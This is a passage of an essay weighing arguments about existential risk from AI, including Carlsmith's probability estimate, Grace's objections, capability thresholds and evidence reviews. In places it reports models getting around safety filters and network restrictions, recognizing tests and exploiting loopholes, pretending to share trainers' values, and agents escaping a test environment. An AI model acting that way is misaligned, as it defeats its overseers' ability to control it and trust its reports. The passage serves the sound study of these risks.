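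The estimate also depends on how many premises the argument is divided into. A cautious person who never assigns a premise more than 90% can reach at most 53% with six premises, and at most 28% if each is split in two, even though the danger is the same. Carlsmith checked for this effect by rewriting the argument with three premises. He gave them 65%, 35% and 20%, which again comes to about 5%. This is weak reassurance, because he already knew the result from the six premises.

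Finally, a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false. For example, somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases, but others add far more. Daniel Kokotajlo's estimates for the six premises multiply to about 44%, yet he put the overall risk at 65%.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objected to the form of the argument because he thought survival, not catastrophe, was the outcome that needs many things to go right. If survival required four successes, each with an 80% chance given the ones before, its chance would be 41%. Multiplying probabilities can therefore make either outcome look unlikely, depending on which one the analyst splits into steps. Carlsmith answers that avoiding steps is also risky, because a single guess about the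 conclusion can hide several conditions that must all hold.

### Grace's counterarguments

Sceptics can examine the steps of the argument too. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace of AI Impacts lists gaps in the usual argument, which she reduces to three claims: superhuman AI systems will probably pursue goals, those goals will probably be very bad for people, and systems with bad goals will probably take control of the future. For most of the gaps, she describes what the world might look like if the gap mattered, so readers can check for those signs.

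She first argues that "goal-directed" is vague. A thermostat pursues a goal in a weak sense, while a much more determined system might keep a room at 68 degrees by upgrading the house, paying for research and building a mining empire. The danger comes from the more determined systems, but buyers may not want those. Employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to staff who advance the company's interests in ways nobody foresaw. If AI customers feel the same, companies could sell systems that make strategic plans for Walmart without trying to control the world on its behalf. That possibility weakens Carlsmith's incentives premise.

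Grace also questions how close an AI system's values must be to ours. A common argument holds that human values are fragile, because leaving out one, such as our dislike of boredom, could ruin the future. Grace replies that faces are fragile in the same way, since a face without a nose looks wrong, yet AI systems that learn from photographs almost never leave out the nose. People's values also differ, so there must be a range of acceptable values instead of a single safe point. If AI learns values as well as it learns faces, its values may fall within that range.

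Grace's comparison with face generators is a good reply to anyone who thinks every small error would be fatal. It doesn't cover a system that understands what its trainers want and only pretends to want it too, because a face generator has no reason to fool the people who inspect its pictures. Grace acknowledges this exception and adds that such a system's values could be almost anything.

Grace is also unconvinced that greater intelligence would bring overwhelming power. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean. Most of the difference comes from what other people have discovered and built. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, one of the cleverest people of his century. So we shouldn't expect a single AI system somewhat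 smarter than any human to outdo a whole society. Grace guesses, however, that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing recorded knowledge and at coordinating, so a large number of them might have the advantages that made humans powerful.

In her last objection, Grace tests the form of the argument by replacing "AI system" with "corporation" throughout. She finds that most of it still works: corporations pursue goals that differ from ours and can do far more than any individual. Yet nobody concludes that they will destroy humanity. Someone might answer that corporations consist of people, or aren't clever or consistent enough. Grace accepts that this could be right, but says the argument about AI should then include those conditions too. Her objection is more useful than the remark that we survived corporations, because answering it requires identifying which differences between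 AI and corporations the danger depends on.

Grace concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but she doesn't see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely.

### Paths to extinction

In an essay for the magazine *Noema*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues assumed for the sake of argument that superintelligence is possible and then asked how it could cause human extinction.

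They reject the idea that cleverer species naturally wipe out less clever ones. Plants helped to cause a mass extinction in the Late Devonian, when their spread changed the atmosphere and about three-quarters of all species died out, many of them presumably brighter than a plant. According to the essay, one species usually drives another to extinction in one of three ways, and the writers check AI against each:

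- Competition for resources. AI could do without people only if the whole economy ran automatically, from mines to data centres.
- Hunting. AI can't hunt people, though it could kill large numbers if someone gave it control of weapons of mass destruction.
- Changing the environment. AI uses energy, but its emissions are small beside those of construction and transport, and people decide how many data centres to build.

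In Carlsmith's terms, the essay mainly disputes disempowerment. It describes the need for physical power concretely, which many warnings about AI don't do. But past extinctions don't show every way a future one could happen, since no earlier species could design a virus or persuade its victims to build what it needed. The essay considers such manipulation and recommends the methods that already work against email scams, such as training and better software. Those methods reduce the number of victims, but some people are still fooled. Carlsmith's conclusion also requires only a permanent loss of control, not extinction.

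Richards and his co-authors also make an argument about priorities, comparing fear of AI to Pascal's wager, in which even a tiny chance of infinite punishment outweighs everything else. This is a fair criticism of anyone who multiplies a tiny probability by an infinite loss. It doesn't apply to Carlsmith's estimate, because 5% is not a tiny probability, or to Jones's spending model, which puts a finite value on each life.

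Richards and colleagues also point out that governments spend fairly little on stopping large asteroids because a strike is so improbable. The asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs hit about 66 million years ago. If one that size comes about once in 66 million years, the chance of a strike in any fifty-year period is less than one in a million, while Carlsmith's estimate for a similar period is one in twenty. The comparison supports giving AI risk a low priority only for readers who already think his estimate is thousands of times too high. Richards and colleagues call extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely but don't give a number.

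They claim the risk shouldn't rank with climate change, nuclear war and pandemics as a global priority, but they don't want research on it to stop.

### Which premise each popular argument disputes

Carlsmith's list makes it possible to ask which estimate, if any, each popular argument would lower.

| Popular argument | Premise it disputes | Effect on Carlsmith's 5% |
|---|---|---|
| The tipping point has already passed | None | None, though wide use may strengthen the incentives |
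| The singularity has already happened | Usually none; "we survived corporations" disputes disempowerment (5) | None, unless AI shares the features that made corporations survivable |
| Superintelligence is far off | Feasibility (1) | Lower, if "far off" means after 2070 |
| Self-improvement will stall | Feasibility (1); also disempowerment (5), since slower progress leaves time to respond | Somewhat lower |
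| A distant danger can wait | None, if the reason is discounting or that work now would be useless; damage (4) and disempowerment (5), if the reason is early warnings or checkpoints | None in the first case, lower in the second |
| The fear distracts from present harms | None | None |
| AI is a normal technology | Mainly difficulty (3), damage (4) and disempowerment (5); feasibility (1) to some extent | Possibly much lower |

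The arguments about the tipping point, distraction and discounting concern how much priority the risk should get. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070 could accept all of them without having any new reason to lower that estimate, though they might have good reasons to spend their time on something else.

The claim that superintelligence is far off does affect the probability of existential catastrophe, but in its usual form it changes the estimate little. The expert panel's forecasts from the spring of 2026 imply roughly a 60% chance of AGI by 2065. The panel's definition differs from Carlsmith's, but replacing his 65% with 60% lowers his total risk estimate only from 5.1% to 4.7%. For the argument to be reassuring, the timeline would have to be closer to the centuries Ng suggests than to the decades the panel forecasts.

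The prediction that self-improvement will stall also weakens Carlsmith's argument less than its defenders might expect. He gave less weight than earlier writers to an intelligence explosion, which is not among his premises. If ordinary research produced capable planners by 2060, the feasibility premise would still be true.

Narayanan and Kapoor's view could lower Carlsmith's total the most. Carlsmith counts limits on a system's abilities and surroundings as ways to make it safe, so spending caps and automatic shutdowns would lower his estimate for the difficulty premise if they worked. Better defences would also make large-scale damage and disempowerment less likely. Halving his probabilities for these three premises (3, 4 and 5) would cut the total from 5.1% to about 0.6%.

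The table covers only Carlsmith's argument, which leaves out deliberate misuse of AI and accumulative risk. Disputing every one of his premises wouldn't show that those dangers were small.

### Thresholds and tests

Popular arguments rely largely on adoption figures, comparisons with things such as Mars or the industrial revolution, and the impressions of well-known experts. Some of this is good evidence on other questions. Adoption figures, for instance, show how much people want to use AI, but they are little help in judging whether an AI system would deceive its makers.

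Risk analysts try to describe how a harm would come about (a threat model), then look for its components in real systems. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches Carlsmith's premises to narrower claims. These include the claims that some AI systems will know they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use, that some capable systems will develop goals that conflict with human goals, and that some of those systems will seek power to achieve their goals. Researchers can test the first claim on today's models.

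Companies also set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they promise extra precautions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released that July, applies two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons:

- A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain and use a weapon that might cause a catastrophe.
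- It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it could replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon of that kind.

Anthropic treated Opus 5 as having reached CB-1 and added protections, including software that screens for dangerous requests in real time. It concluded that the model hadn't reached CB-2. It also judged that Opus 5 was not close to replacing Anthropic's researchers, which is relevant to whether AI could soon run AI research by itself.

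Anthropic's threat model for misaligned AI has three conditions: people rely heavily on the system, it has wide access to sensitive assets, and it can act on its own and hide what it does. The company rated the overall risk as very low. When it monitored internal use of the model, it found occasional attempts to get around safety filters or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to access a service illegitimately. The aim was to finish the user's task, not to pursue a separate goal. These attempts appeared in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored responses, which could still mean nearly a hundred cases in a million.

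A threshold is useful because a company states it before knowing the result, so a model can turn out to be over or under it. The statement that "the singularity has begun" can't be tested this way. But these thresholds are less exact than they look. Anthropic admits that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model has reached CB-1, and the company that sells the model makes the decision. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi rejects part of the card's reasoning about experiments the model failed. He thinks what matters is what a clever user could get the model to do, and that no such user would let it sit idle for eight hours of a 24-hour study that cost $10,000.

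Tests also have a more basic weakness, which is that models can recognize when they are being tested and can exploit loopholes in the tests. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that both had become more common, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, including people on both sides of the dispute. Kapoor was one of its writers, and Acemoglu, Narayanan and Russell were among its senior advisers.

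Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments. If governments act too early, they may be stuck with rules that don't work, and if they wait for conclusive data, the harm may come first. People who favor waiting and people who favor acting now each tend to mention only one of these risks.

### The charge that risk analysis is speculative

Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, called the claim that AI could escape control and destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative" in an interview that Swoboda and colleagues quote. Dubhashi and Lappin said much the same. Carlsmith's report partly confirms this, since the six percentages he multiplies are personal judgements, and multiplying them doesn't make them reliable. He wrote that the story felt like "a very specific way things could go", and that visions of the future of this type are usually wrong.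 He also noted that most of the people he discussed it with were friends and colleagues who already worried about AI, as he did.

The best recent review of the evidence also gives the critics some support. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to a loss of control, such as strategic deception and the ability to self-replicate. Three of the researchers separately judged whether each study measured what it claimed to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results would hold outside the laboratory.

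The researchers rated the evidence for loss of control "weakly plausible", and gave six of the eight properties the same rating. They rated the evidence on copying only "speculative", because the two studies pointed in opposite directions, and the evidence on models' awareness of their own situation leaned slightly against it. No study did well on whether its results would hold in the real world. Several of the researchers, including Uuk, work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on this risk, so they had little reason to make the evidence look weak.

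Uuk and colleagues use "weakly plausible" to describe the quality of the evidence, and they warn against reading it as a low probability. They covered systems available up to mid-2025, which were already out of date. Some of the evidence may also be impossible to get responsibly, because researchers would have to let an AI system try to spread across the internet and resist removal to prove that it could. The later attack on Hugging Face was a real but limited case of agents leaving a test environment.

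Reassuring predictions such as "there is nothing to worry about" are also guesses, but they don't include separate estimates that a reader can change. Carlsmith assigns a probability to each step of his argument, so a reader who thinks 40% is absurd for disempowerment can replace it and recalculate the total.

### A sceptic's complaint about sceptics

Swoboda and colleagues noticed that scepticism about AI risk appears often in the popular press, but academics have seldom worked it out carefully. They also found that writers on both sides use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" as if they meant the same thing.

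A blogger at The Deep Dish, who used to fear superintelligence but no longer does, says he is "pretty embarrassed" by his fellow sceptics' arguments. He thinks most of them either say that the danger sounds like science fiction or mock the worriers for having reinvented religion. Neither remark shows that any step in the argument for the danger is false, and plenty of real technology once sounded like science fiction.

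His own case is better because it gives reasons that bear on particular steps of Carlsmith's argument. He argues that a language model has nothing at stake. A living thing has to keep its temperature and blood pressure within limits or die, and he thinks real wants grow out of that need. He concludes that present methods can't produce a true agent. If he is right, the systems in Carlsmith's argument are further away than they look. But Carlsmith requires only that a system make plans and carry them out, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face broke in without having any bodily needs.

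He also doubts that a superintelligence could have monstrous goals. Following the physicist David Deutsch, he argues that a mind able to explain anything could also work out moral truths, so a more advanced mind would be morally better than ours. Here he disputes the catastrophe premise, which few of the popular arguments address. Carlsmith's counterexample is a machine programmed to lose at chess. Making it more intelligent will make it better at losing but won't persuade it that it ought to win.

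The blogger himself also notes that people can explain a great deal and have worked on morality for thousands of years, yet still run factory farms. He wonders why a young AI wouldn't do serious damage while it was growing up, even if it would eventually become wise and good. Carlsmith's conclusion would be true if that damage were permanent.
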